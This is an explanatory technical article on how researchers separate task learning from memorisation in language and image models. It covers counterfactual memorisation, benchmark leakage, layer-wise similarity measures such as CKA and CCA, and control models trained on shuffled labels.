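# Telling task learning from memorisation by comparing a model's representations before and after training

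## What it means to learn a task or to memorise examples

A neural network that scores well after training may have learned the task, memorised the training examples, or done some of each. Learning the task means acquiring a computation that gives right answers on new examples of it. Memorisation means doing well on an example only because it was in the training data. One way to find out how much of each took place is to record the numbers the network computes internally for the same inputs before and after training, then work out what kind of learning would explain the change.

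### Layers, checkpoints and seeds

A language model takes a text split into tokens (words, pieces of words or, in a program, operators and brackets) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. It does this with a stack of layers, each of which receives a vector of numbers for each token, changes it and passes it to the next layer. The vector a layer produces is the model's representation, or hidden state, of the input at that point. How a layer changes its vectors depends on the model's parameters, which may number in the billions.

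To set a model's parameters, the training program computes a loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to lower it. One pass through the data is an epoch, and a copy of the model saved during training is a checkpoint. Developers usually start with pretraining on a very large general corpus, then do fine-tuning, a shorter round on narrower data. StarCoder, a code model with 15 billion parameters, was trained in a similar way. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026), its developers pretrained StarCoderBase on a corpus of 250 billion tokens, then trained it for about two more epochs on the 35 billion tokens of Python in that corpus. For this second round, StarCoderBase is the model before training and StarCoder is the model after. In small laboratory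 experiments, the model before training is often a network with random parameters.

Some parts of training are also random, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. A single number, the seed, determines them. Two runs that differ only in their seed give different models, even when the models score the same.

### Why the loss and the score leave the question open

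Task learning and memorisation both lower the training loss. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues compare the two in *TRAP* (2026). They trained models on fictional job applications to supply each applicant's portal number, which followed from six details in the application by a rule that the text never stated. They tested five versions of the rule, from a small lookup table to a scrambling formula with six terms, and kept everything else in the applications the same. With the easiest rule, the models found the pattern within a few epochs and had memorised almost nothing by the time the loss on fresh data reached its minimum. With the harder rules, the models never found the pattern and reduced the loss in the only way left, by memorising which number went with each applicant's name and ID.

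A falling training loss is therefore compatible with both learning the task and memorising examples. *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2021) reports that Code2Vec, a network that turns a piece of code into a vector, reached nearly the same training performance when part of the training data carried wrong labels as it did on the original data. Code2Seq, a related design, could not fit the wrong labels perfectly. Training performance may therefore reveal memorisation when a model is short of capacity, but not when it has capacity to spare.

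The usual remedy is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, which works as long as the problems are new to the model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested whether they were by giving models a few solved problems and one unsolved problem from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and letting them continue writing after the answer. Another exercise counted as leaked only if the output contained its complete text and reference solution, apart from differences in spacing and capitals. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3 percent of the set this way, in one case including the misspelling "examble". It scored 100.00 on HumanEval, but 3.66 when leaked exercises earned no credit.

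The second figure is the share of exercises that did not leak, all of which the model solved. The other 96 points are therefore no evidence that the model can program, though the second figure does not show that it cannot.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed case on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from public software projects. For over 65 percent of the reports, each model examined could produce task-specific details that were not in the prompt, such as the names of the affected files, before seeing the code. The researchers then reworded the reports, renamed and reordered parts of the projects, and rewrote code near the bugs without changing what the programs do. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes did not lower success rates on bug reports written after the models' release, so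 the drop on the old reports probably reflects lost familiarity rather than added difficulty. The models therefore relied partly on familiar names and layouts, but could still fix some of the bugs without them.

### A definition by what would have happened otherwise

One way to define memorisation is by fragility. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, alter a prompt slightly, then a little more, and measure the steepest fall in answer quality. They acknowledge that a steep fall may occur because the model memorised the original or because it lacks the knowledge to handle the variant. A definition of memorisation should identify the cause of the fall, so fragility alone is not enough.

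Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, supplied one that does, for networks that assign labels. A network has memorised an example if it gets the label right when the example was in its training data, and would probably get it wrong had it trained on the same data without that example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried the idea over to text:

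$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S'), x)]$$

Here A is the training procedure, S and S′ are random subsets of the data, A(S) is the model that results from training on S, and M measures the model's performance on example x. The first term is the expected performance on x over training sets that contain x, and the second is the same expectation over training sets that do not. Both expectations also average over randomness in training, so performing well on x with one random seed by chance does not count as memorisation.

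Take a made-up function:

```
def parcel_fee(kg):
    return 4.35 + 1.17 * kg
```

Let M be the fraction of tokens in the second line that the model predicts correctly, given everything before them. The line has six tokens if each number counts as one. Suppose that models trained with this function predict all six, so the first term is 1. Suppose also that models trained without it, whose training data still included thousands of other pricing functions, predict `return`, `+`, `*` and `kg` but neither price. The second term is then 4/6, and mem(x) is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, all of it from the two prices. If the function were `to_grams`, with the body `return 1000 * kg`, both groups of models would presumably predict every token correctly, and mem(x) would be zero even if the trained model reproduced the function exactly, so exact reproduction alone does not count as memorisation under this definition.

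Zhang and colleagues estimated the two averages by training 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. Some models therefore trained on any given document and others did not, so there was no need to retrain for each document. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65, while notices about stock options, written from one template, scored about 0.04. The low score does not rule out memorisation, because leaving out one notice changes little while hundreds of near-copies remain. Programmers copy a lot of code, so when x is a piece of code, "trained without x" has to mean that x's near-duplicates were left out too.

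Most models of practical size are too large to train hundreds of times. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train only two: they split the data at random, train one model on each half, and measure how much more probability each model gives to its own half's examples than the other model does. Meeus and colleagues, who look for functional memorisation (the logic of a training function reproduced in different text), use an earlier checkpoint as the model that hasn't seen the example. This before/after comparison takes even less compute. However, the earlier checkpoint may already have trained on the example. StarCoderBase trained on the same Python files as StarCoder, so comparing the two measures only the effect of the repeated exposure. The earlier checkpoint also lacks the rest of the later training, so if performance on `parcel_fee` rises between the two checkpoints, part of the rise may be task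 learning from other pricing functions.

Feldman showed that memorisation, averaged over the training set, equals in expectation the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. This is because an example is new to any model trained without it. One model and a held-out set, which contains examples of the same kind kept out of training, therefore give an estimate of how much the model memorised on average, but not of which examples it memorised.

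### Both at once

A model can learn a task and memorise examples at the same time. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, and made 35 percent of the training answers wrong. Without regularisation (measures such as a penalty on large parameters), the networks reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and also solved nearly all the sums that were not in the training data. When the researchers removed the neurons responsible for memorising, the networks reproduced fewer of the wrong answers, while accuracy on new sums stayed high.

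The separation is not always so clean. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) raised the share of wrong answers to 80 percent. The rule then hardly showed in the network's output, but the network had still learned it. When they kept only the strongest periodic component of each neuron's weights, the network solved new sums almost perfectly. Dividing the network neuron by neuron worked less well, which suggests that individual neurons help both to apply the rule and to memorise examples. Both experiments depend on knowing in advance what a correct solution of modular addition looks like inside a network, and nobody knows the equivalent for writing programs.

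A model can combine task learning and memorisation within one example. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer model on four-digit addition with 5 percent of the answers wrong. By the end of training, it almost always reproduced these wrong answers. Yet for these same sums, its second-layer hidden states still indicated the correct first digit about half the time and the memorised one about a tenth of the time. The memorised digit overtook the correct one only near the output.

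Memorising may even be part of doing a task well. Feldman considers data in which many kinds of case occur once. A learner cannot tell whether such a case is a fluke or the only example so far of a kind that will recur, so it does best to memorise both. In his numerical example, with 50,000 possible cases and 50,000 samples of them, about 17 percent of the samples are one-offs, and a learner that does not fit them loses roughly 7 percentage points of accuracy on new data. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyse mathematically what determines the balance between learning a rule that generates some labels and memorising the rest, which are random "facts". Spare capacity lets a network do both, while stronger regularisation can improve its learning of the rule but weaken its memorisation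 of the facts.

Task learning and memorisation can't be reliably told apart by which appears first, either. Du and colleagues saw correct answers first and memorised wrong ones later. Liu and Lu found wrong labels slightly ahead in the first epochs when every training step used the whole dataset. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that learning and memorisation emerge at roughly the same time in early pretraining. A researcher therefore cannot treat an early checkpoint as the one that learned the task and a late one as the one that memorised examples. It is more sensible to ask how much of a model's performance depends on each, and on which examples.

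### Four reasons why a representation changes

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on a few thousand functions like `parcel_fee` and finds that its hidden states have moved. At least four things could have moved them:

1. The structure of the task: a fee is a fixed charge plus a rate times the weight.
2. Individual examples: the prices 4.35 and 1.17 belong to `parcel_fee`.
3. The format or style of the data: every function has one argument, a name in lower case and a body of one line.
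4. Random drift: the run had one seed and not another. Some of the resulting differences have no effect on any answer. Two neurons in the same layer can trade places, connections included, and the network computes exactly what it did before.

Every check for task learning has to separate the first of these from the other three. Format is perhaps the most misleading of those three, because learning it can raise scores on new problems too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes tuning to a benchmark's answer format from leakage, because a developer can tune to the format without any test item entering the training data. Held-out examples share the format of the seen ones, so comparing the two groups will not remove the effect of format.

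That is why the checks need a third model besides the one before and the one after. The common template has five parts, and with the fee functions it looks like this:

| Part | In the fee example | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Model before | The checkpoint at the start of fine-tuning | Abilities already present |
| Model after | The same model once fine-tuning ends | (the model in question) |
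| Control model | The same checkpoint, fine-tuned on the same names and bodies paired at random | Effects of format and of training as such |
| Seen examples | Functions from the fine-tuning data | (the place to look for memorisation) |
| Held-out examples | Fee functions kept out of that data | Effects of individual examples |

Because representations drift, both the trained model and the control need several training runs with different random seeds. The researcher can then compare the models' representations of the examples with a similarity measure, which gives one number for how alike two sets of representations are, or measure the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the representations.

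A suitable control model is harder to obtain than it appears from the table. A control trained on random pairings has no rule to learn, and in the portal-number experiment of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, models memorised more when they could not learn the rule. The control will therefore tend to have both less task structure and more memorisation than the model trained on the task, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of learning the task.

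Held-out examples must also be new to the model before fine-tuning, which is hard to ensure for code. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes that popular code benchmarks overlap substantially with the open corpora used for pretraining, and that models score higher on the overlap. If an example left out of fine-tuning was in the pretraining data, the model's representation of it may already reflect that exposure before fine-tuning begins.

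### What counts as a small code model

A small code model is a language model with up to about 3 billion parameters that is trained on programs. The limit is a convention. *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) also has a dividing line at 3 billion but still calls models of up to 10 billion small, while *Language Models for Code Optimization* (2025) stops at 1 billion and describes its scale as provisional. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder models are typical examples. *How Small is Enough?* (2025) tested that family on program repair at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, as well as at larger sizes. StarCoder is much larger, at 15 billion parameters, while the addition networks are far smaller and have never processed code. Findings about StarCoder or the addition networks may therefore not carry over unchanged to small code models.

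## How far the representations moved

The simplest before/after comparison measures how much each layer's representations changed. The researcher runs the same inputs through the model before and after training, saves the hidden states from every layer, and computes how similar the two models' states are at each layer. This needs no labels and no further training. An input program has one hidden state per token in each layer, so researchers often average these into one vector per program, although some compare the two models token by token.

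X contains the representations a layer produces before training, and Y those it produces afterwards. Each is a table of numbers with one row per input and one column per coordinate of the representation vector (roughly, per neuron).

### Four similarity measures

Cosine similarity is the easiest to compute. It compares an input's vector before training, x_i, with the same input's vector afterwards, y_i:

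$$\cos(x_i, y_i) = \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The researcher then averages it over the inputs. Because it compares the vectors coordinate by coordinate, it is only useful if each coordinate has the same role in both models. This is reasonable to assume for a checkpoint and its fine-tuned copy, but not for models trained from different seeds, whose neurons may be in a different order.

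Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the relations between inputs instead. The researcher computes the cosine between every two inputs within the model before, does the same within the model after, and correlates the two sets of cosines:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \text{corr}\big(\cos(x_i,x_j),\ \cos(y_i,y_j)\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i,j$$

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares relations between inputs, but with inner products, so that long vectors count for more. After subtracting each column's average, the researcher computes

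$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until one of the tables has no directions left. The score is the average of the c correlations:

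$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \text{corr}(Xw_i,\ Yv_i), \qquad \text{CCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\rho_i$$

A plain average gives every direction the same weight, including those that hardly matter to the layer. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many of the correlations were still changing long after a network's performance had settled, and concluded that these directions were probably noise. Their projection-weighted version gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's output:

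$$\text{PWCCA}(X,Y) = \sum_{i=1}^{c}\alpha_i\rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j \lvert\langle h_i,\, x^{(j)}\rangle\rvert$$

Here h_i is the weighted sum Xw_i scaled to length 1, x^(j) is the j-th column of X, and the weights α_i add up to 1. Morcos and colleagues used this version to compare networks trained on correct labels and networks trained on random labels.

### A worked example

For example, four short functions might have the representations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) before training. If training triples the first coordinate, they become (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1).

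For the first function, the cosine is (1·3 + 1·1) / (√2 · √10) = 4/4.47 = 0.89. The other three give the same value.

Every column already averages zero, so CKA needs no centring. YᵀX is diagonal, with entries 12 and 4, so the numerator is 144 + 16 = 160. XᵀX and YᵀY are also diagonal, with entries 4 and 4 for XᵀX and 36 and 4 for YᵀY, so the denominator is √32 · √1312 = 204.9. CKA is therefore 0.78.

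CCA gives 1.00 because each coordinate after training is an exact multiple of the same coordinate before training. RSA, calculated over the six pairs of different functions, gives 0.59.

Suppose instead that training triples the second coordinate. The two coordinates swap roles in the arithmetic, so every score is the same as before.

Yet the two changes could mean very different things. Suppose the first coordinate is positive for functions that add a fixed charge and negative for the rest, while the second is positive for functions that somebody labelled "A" after tossing a coin. Tripling the first coordinate makes a distinction that belongs to the task more prominent, while tripling the second does the same for an arbitrary label, which a model can only memorise. No formula that uses only X and Y can show which change reflects the task, because neither table records what its coordinates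 stand for.

The example also shows how much the scores depend on the measure: the same change looks moderate by cosine, larger by RSA, and like no change at all by CCA. This follows from their invariances, the transformations of either set of representations that leave the score the same:

| Measure | Rotating the space or swapping coordinates | Multiplying everything by one positive factor | Any invertible linear transformation | Adding the same vector to every input | Score in the example |
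|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | can change | same | can change | can change | 0.89 |
| RSA | same | same | can change | can change | 0.59 |
| Linear CKA | same | same | can change | same | 0.78 |
| CCA | same | same | same | same | 1.00 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | can change | same | can change | same | 1.00 |

Projection-weighted CCA loses most of CCA's invariances because its weights depend on the original coordinates.

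Researchers disagree about whether a measure should be unaffected by every invertible linear transformation. One argument in favour is that the next layer can adjust its weights to undo such a transformation, so that the network computes what it did before. But the next layer may not adjust. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's outputs, which is an invertible linear transformation but changes what the network does. A model's behaviour may therefore have changed even if a before/after comparison gives a CCA score of 1.00.

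CCA also needs many inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that any measure with CCA's invariance gives the same score for any two full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. The hidden states of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, have 1,152 coordinates, so a thousand test functions with one vector each would be too few. Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten image networks that differed only in their random starting values, and checked whether each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer in the other networks. It was 99.3 percent of the time when measured with linear CKA, and 11.1 percent with projection-weighted CCA. But all the measures did reasonably well on transformers, the design behind most language models.

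CKA can be misleading with small samples too. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a few dozen unrelated vectors are almost at right angles to one another in any model, so two models with nothing in common can still get a high score. A simple control is to shuffle the rows of one table, so that the rows of the two tables no longer match by input, and compute CKA again. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.79 between two layers of a robot-control model and 0.02 after shuffling, so sample size does not explain the 0.79.

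### What happened to the layers in fine-tuning

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed profile for code models in *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*. They worked mainly with UniXcoder, which has 12 layers and about 126 million parameters, and fine-tuned it separately on five tasks: finding code that matches a description, detecting functions that do the same thing, summarising code, generating code, and completing the next line. They used RSA to compare each fine-tuned model with the original on 5,000 code snippets. On all five tasks, the similarity was at least 0.95 in the bottom five layers and above 0.8 in the bottom nine. In the top layer it was 0.5 or lower, except on code completion.

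Shi and colleagues attribute the exception to pretraining, in which UniXcoder's top layer had already learned to predict missing tokens, a task much like completing a line of code. If they are right, the top layer's representations move further when the new task's output differs more from the output learned in pretraining. A small movement would then not mean that the model learned little.

Other models also changed most in their later layers. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) reports that in BERT, a text model fine-tuned on three classification tasks, cosine similarity was about 1.0 in the first layers and dropped noticeably beyond layer 10. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.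 In the largest model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64 and fell to about 0.94 at the end. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

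An RSA of 0.5 and a CKA of 0.94 are not on the same scale, and the models had different training, so these figures don't show that UniXcoder changed far more than OLMo 2. Model size may also matter. Li and colleagues also measured the change in attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The average divergence was about 7 to 10 in Llama 3.2 1B and no more than about 1 in Llama 2 7B. The two models come from different generations, so size may not be the only reason. Still, small models could ordinarily change by amounts that would be striking in large ones.

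A high similarity score can also hide a good deal of change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. He used 2,000 examples for each of the first three tasks and 50 for the fourth. In the three layers he examined, the cosine similarity between hidden states before and after fine-tuning never fell below 0.960.

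He then passed the same hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of about 262,000. People can often interpret these features, for example as a sign of Python syntax or of an apology. Google had trained the autoencoder on the model's hidden states from before fine-tuning, and Chopra kept it fixed. The cosine between the feature vectors from before and after training on logical inference was 0.874 in layer 7, 0.830 in layer 13 and 0.557 in layer 22, while the hidden states in layer 22 still had a cosine of 0.960.

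Part of the explanation may be that hidden states share a large component. If each of the four functions above had a third coordinate of 10 both before and after training, tripling the first coordinate would give a cosine of 0.98 instead of 0.89, although the functions would have moved just as far relative to one another. CKA would still be 0.78, because subtracting the averages removes the shared component. Anyone who reports a cosine close to 1 should therefore also report a centred measure.

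The drop in the feature score is harder to interpret. A feature is active only above a threshold, so a small shift in the hidden state can switch it on or off. The dictionary may also fit the model less well after fine-tuning, which would lower the score even if nothing important had changed. A useful baseline would be the drop from shifting the hidden states the same distance in a random direction.

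The features do give some indication of content, which a single similarity score cannot, but the content was not always what the training data would suggest. Chopra used a language model to sort the most disrupted features into categories. In layer 22, code-related features formed the largest group after training on logical inference and after training on mathematics, neither of which involves programming. The numbers are small, though, at four of ten features for logical inference and five of twenty for mathematics.

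### Whether late change is a sign of memorisation

There is some experimental evidence that memorisation happens in the late layers. In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) trained a small image network with four blocks of filters and an output layer. They started from random parameters and used CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes. They made the labels increasingly random and used CKA to compare each layer before and after training. The more random the labels, the less the representations changed, especially in the early layers. They concluded that memorisation happened mainly in the last layer. The last layer was enough to memorise a few examples, but with more data the earlier layers changed too.

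However, the later layers also changed more than the early ones when all the labels were correct. In this experiment, memorisation differed from task learning in how little it changed the early layers.

Even that difference reversed when Goerttler and Obermayer started from a network that had already trained on correct labels. The representations, including those in the early layers, then changed more as the labels became more random. After training on completely random labels, they were closer to those of the untrained network than to those of the pretrained one. The network had apparently unlearned structure that did not help it memorise. Fine-tuning on a different set of images, correctly labelled photographs of house numbers, changed the early layers much less than random labels did.

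The second experiment is closer to fine-tuning a language model, because both start from a pretrained network. It suggests that change in the early layers is the warning sign and change in the late layers is normal, but I would not rely heavily on this result.

The network was a tiny image classifier, and all of its training labels were random. Memorising the prices in a few hundred fee functions may not require a language model to unlearn anything.

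The larger problem is that ordinary task training produces late change. An observation is evidence of memorisation only if it is more likely when a model memorises than when it learns the task. Suppose nine out of ten models that learn a task change mostly in the late layers, and so do nine out of ten that memorise. Finding late change would then not alter the odds that a model had memorised. The real proportions are unknown, but UniXcoder, BERT, OLMo 2 and the four models of Li and colleagues all changed most near the output after training on ordinary tasks.

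There are several reasons to expect later layers to change more, whatever the model learns. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so changes can accumulate on the way up. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output. In OLMo 2 13B, the weights of the last layer changed about twice as much as those of the early layers. The layers that change most may be predictable in advance. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they coincide with the layers where CKA shows an abrupt change from one layer to the next.

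Output format also has a large effect. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, it made more difference to the late layers than the choice of training tasks did. The paper compares two versions of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. One version outputs movements as discrete tokens and the other as continuous numbers. On the same tasks, the cosine similarity between their last layers was between 0.917 and 0.938. Four models with continuous output but different training tasks were more alike, at 0.973 to 0.992.

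A model can also learn the task in its late layers. Shi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the lower layers frozen, so that only the upper ones could change. They scored the models on code search by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right snippet always comes first. On test queries, the fully trained model scored 0.720. The score was 0.718 with the bottom nine layers frozen, and still 0.694 with eleven of the twelve frozen. GraphCodeBERT, a similar model, scored 0.156 before any fine-tuning. Changing only the last layer was therefore enough for most of the improvement on new queries, which the model could not have achieved by memorising training pairs.

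On some tasks, the layers that move most are not the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues taught OLMo 2 models school mathematics using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The 1-billion-parameter model solved 13.5 percent of the problems with matrices only in its top fifth of layers, and 19 percent with matrices in all layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, putting the matrices in a single segment away from both ends raised the score from 28 to 37.5 percent. Li and colleagues similarly found only a weak relation between how much a layer changed and how much it contributed to the answers.

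A layer profile is more informative when compared with a control model's. If both models changed equally in the late layers, the change gives no reason to suspect memorisation or to credit task learning. If they differ, the researcher still has to rule out differences between seeds. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports such a check on three fine-tuning runs with different seeds. Their CKA profiles correlated at 0.99, and the largest change was always around the third-to-last layer. This agreement makes random drift an unlikely cause, but the format could still explain the change because it is the same in every run.

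An average over all inputs may also miss memorisation that affects only a few of them. If the representations of 990 functions stay the same and those of ten rotate by 90 degrees, the mean cosine similarity is 0.99. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) describes a measure related to CKA that scores each input separately, based on how its similarities to the other inputs changed. A researcher can use it to find the ten functions whose representations moved, but not to tell whether they moved because the model memorised those functions or because it had the most to learn from them.

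## Comparison with models trained on random labels

Researchers need a known case of memorisation to judge whether a layer profile looks like memorisation. They usually create one by training a control model on data with no rule to learn. For example, they shuffle the labels on a set of pictures, so that a picture of a frog may be labelled "truck", and train a network until it gets every label right. Nothing in the pictures predicts the shuffled labels, so the network must have memorised them.

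### Building the control

The researcher shuffles the labels once and trains every control network on the same shuffled copy. If each network had its own random labels, the networks would differ partly because they had memorised different labels, and the researcher could not tell how much of the difference came from how they memorised them. Morcos and colleagues gave all their memorising networks the same random labels for CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes.

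The labels need to be fully random for this comparison. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) replaced each label by a random draw with probability p, for values of p from 20 to 100 percent. A random draw sometimes returns the old label, so with K classes the expected share of labels that change is p − p/K. With ten classes and p at 80 percent, 72 percent of the labels change. For example, 28 percent of frog images are still labelled "frog", while each of the nine wrong labels covers only 8 percent. The right label is still the most common one, so a network can learn the task from it. The labels become equally common only when p reaches 100 percent.

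The networks trained on true labels and on random labels should be alike in every other respect, including their inputs and seeds. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) used seeds 1000 to 1019 for both groups, so each network had a counterpart with the same starting parameters. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, should also match. When Morcos and colleagues compared 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the representations fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates, although the training losses were similar.

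Regularisation is harder to keep equal because it can stop a network from fitting random labels. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, switched off weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, so that their networks could memorise. They switched it back on as a check, and the memorising networks still differed from one another.

Matching both training length and final training loss is difficult because random labels take longer to fit. Attri and Guth measured how many epochs a network needed to reach 95 percent accuracy on its training data. For the full 50,000 pictures, their fitted curves give about 12 epochs with true labels and 36 with random ones. A control trained on random labels for only 12 epochs has not finished memorising, while one trained to the same loss as the true-label model has had about three times as many updates, and some of its change may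 be drift.

Morcos and colleagues trained all their networks for 100 epochs, by which time both groups had a training loss near zero. This works for small networks trained from scratch, but fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs. In that case, a researcher can save checkpoints of the control during training and make the comparison twice, once after equal numbers of steps and once at equal loss. If both comparisons give the same result, it doesn't depend on whether the models were matched by steps or by loss.

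The researcher should also check that the control memorised its data. Attri and Guth found that networks had to be wider (with more filters and neurons per layer) to fit random labels as the number of pictures grew. A control that is too narrow fits the labels only partly, so its representations are weak evidence about memorisation.

### How far different seeds agree

Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on the true labels and five on random labels, all with the same architecture but different seeds. This gave ten pairs of generalising networks, ten pairs of memorising networks and 25 mixed pairs, which they compared layer by layer with projection-weighted CCA.

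In the early layers, all the pairs were about equally similar. This is plausible, since a network probably needs to detect edges and simple textures whatever labels it is trained on. In the later layers, the generalising networks were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks resembled each other no more than they resembled a network trained on the true labels, even though they had learned exactly the same labels as each other.

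If the representations of two memorising models differ as much as those of a memorising and a generalising model, a model's distance from a memorising model does not show whether it has memorised. Researchers can instead measure how well models trained with different seeds agree. They train the model on the real task with several seeds, train the controls with the same seeds, and check whether the real-task models have more similar representations in the later layers than the controls do. If so, something in the real data that was missing from the shuffled data led different runs towards similar solutions.

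Even the generalising networks differed considerably from one another, with distances in the later layers well above zero. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, which compare networks coordinate by coordinate, showed no difference between the groups. Unweighted CCA showed the broad pattern, but not that the generalising networks became more alike again in the last two layers.

The choice of inputs matters most when comparing output layers. On the training pictures, the networks within each group had to give the same answers, so their output layers were nearly identical. On test pictures, only the generalising networks still had similar outputs. A comparison of the last layers should therefore use held-out inputs.

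Attri and Guth looked at this difference more closely, with 20 networks per group. After every epoch, they recorded the probabilities each network gave to the ten classes and measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities. With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test pictures. With random labels, the networks diverged at first, then agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures. On test pictures, they became more confident but disagreed more as training went on. The label a network gave to a new picture depended on the network's seed, and across many seeds the predictions were spread evenly over the ten classes.

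The twenty networks trained on random labels disagreed less than they would have if each had picked a favourite label at random with the same confidence. Attri and Guth also trained networks on random pixels instead of photographs, and these disagreed about as much as independent random choices would. The photographs seem to have given the memorising networks something in common, even though the labels were unrelated to the photographs.

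Gu and Tresp reached a similar conclusion without comparing hidden states. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, then searched for generated pictures that produced one network's strongest response for a class, such as "ship". They showed these pictures to a second network and measured how much its output probabilities differed from the first network's. Networks trained on true labels gave very similar outputs even when they had different designs, whereas networks trained on random labels gave different outputs even when only the seed had changed. The networks became gradually less alike as the share of random labels increased.

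Because the decline is gradual, a researcher could calibrate the check by training controls with, say, a quarter, half and all of the labels shuffled, then comparing the real model's agreement between seeds with theirs. The comparison would only hold for models of the same size and training settings, because these also affect agreement.

Narrower networks converge to less similar solutions than wider ones, even when they all learn the same task. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks on the true labels at 13 widths, from a quarter to seven times the standard size. The average distance between networks fell from about 0.47 in the narrowest group to 0.28 in the widest. Before training, the distances were 0.67 and 0.63, so most of the effect came from what the networks learned rather than from their size. Low agreement in a narrow model, such as a small code model, is therefore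 not evidence of memorisation unless a control of the same width agrees even less.

Networks with more similar representations also had higher test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.96 between distance and accuracy. Morcos and colleagues suggest that similarity on the training data could predict test accuracy without a held-out set. However, the groups also differed in width, which affects both quantities, so the correlation may be much weaker among models of the same width.

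### Whether the measures can tell the groups apart

Morcos and colleagues compared random and true labels on only one kind of network, using only a handful of similarity measures. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures on networks for images, language and graphs (data made of linked points). One of its six tests uses groups of five models, with a different share of the training labels randomised for each group. The test checks whether a measure gives two models from the same group a higher similarity score than two models from different groups.

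They scored each measure by the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it, they ranked every pair of models from most to least similar and counted a pair as a hit if both models came from the same group. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of pairs so far that are hits, and recall is the share of all hits found so far. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision at the hits. For example, two groups of two models give six pairs, two of which are hits. If the hits rank first and third, the precisions at those hits are 1/1 and 2/3, and the score is about 0.83.

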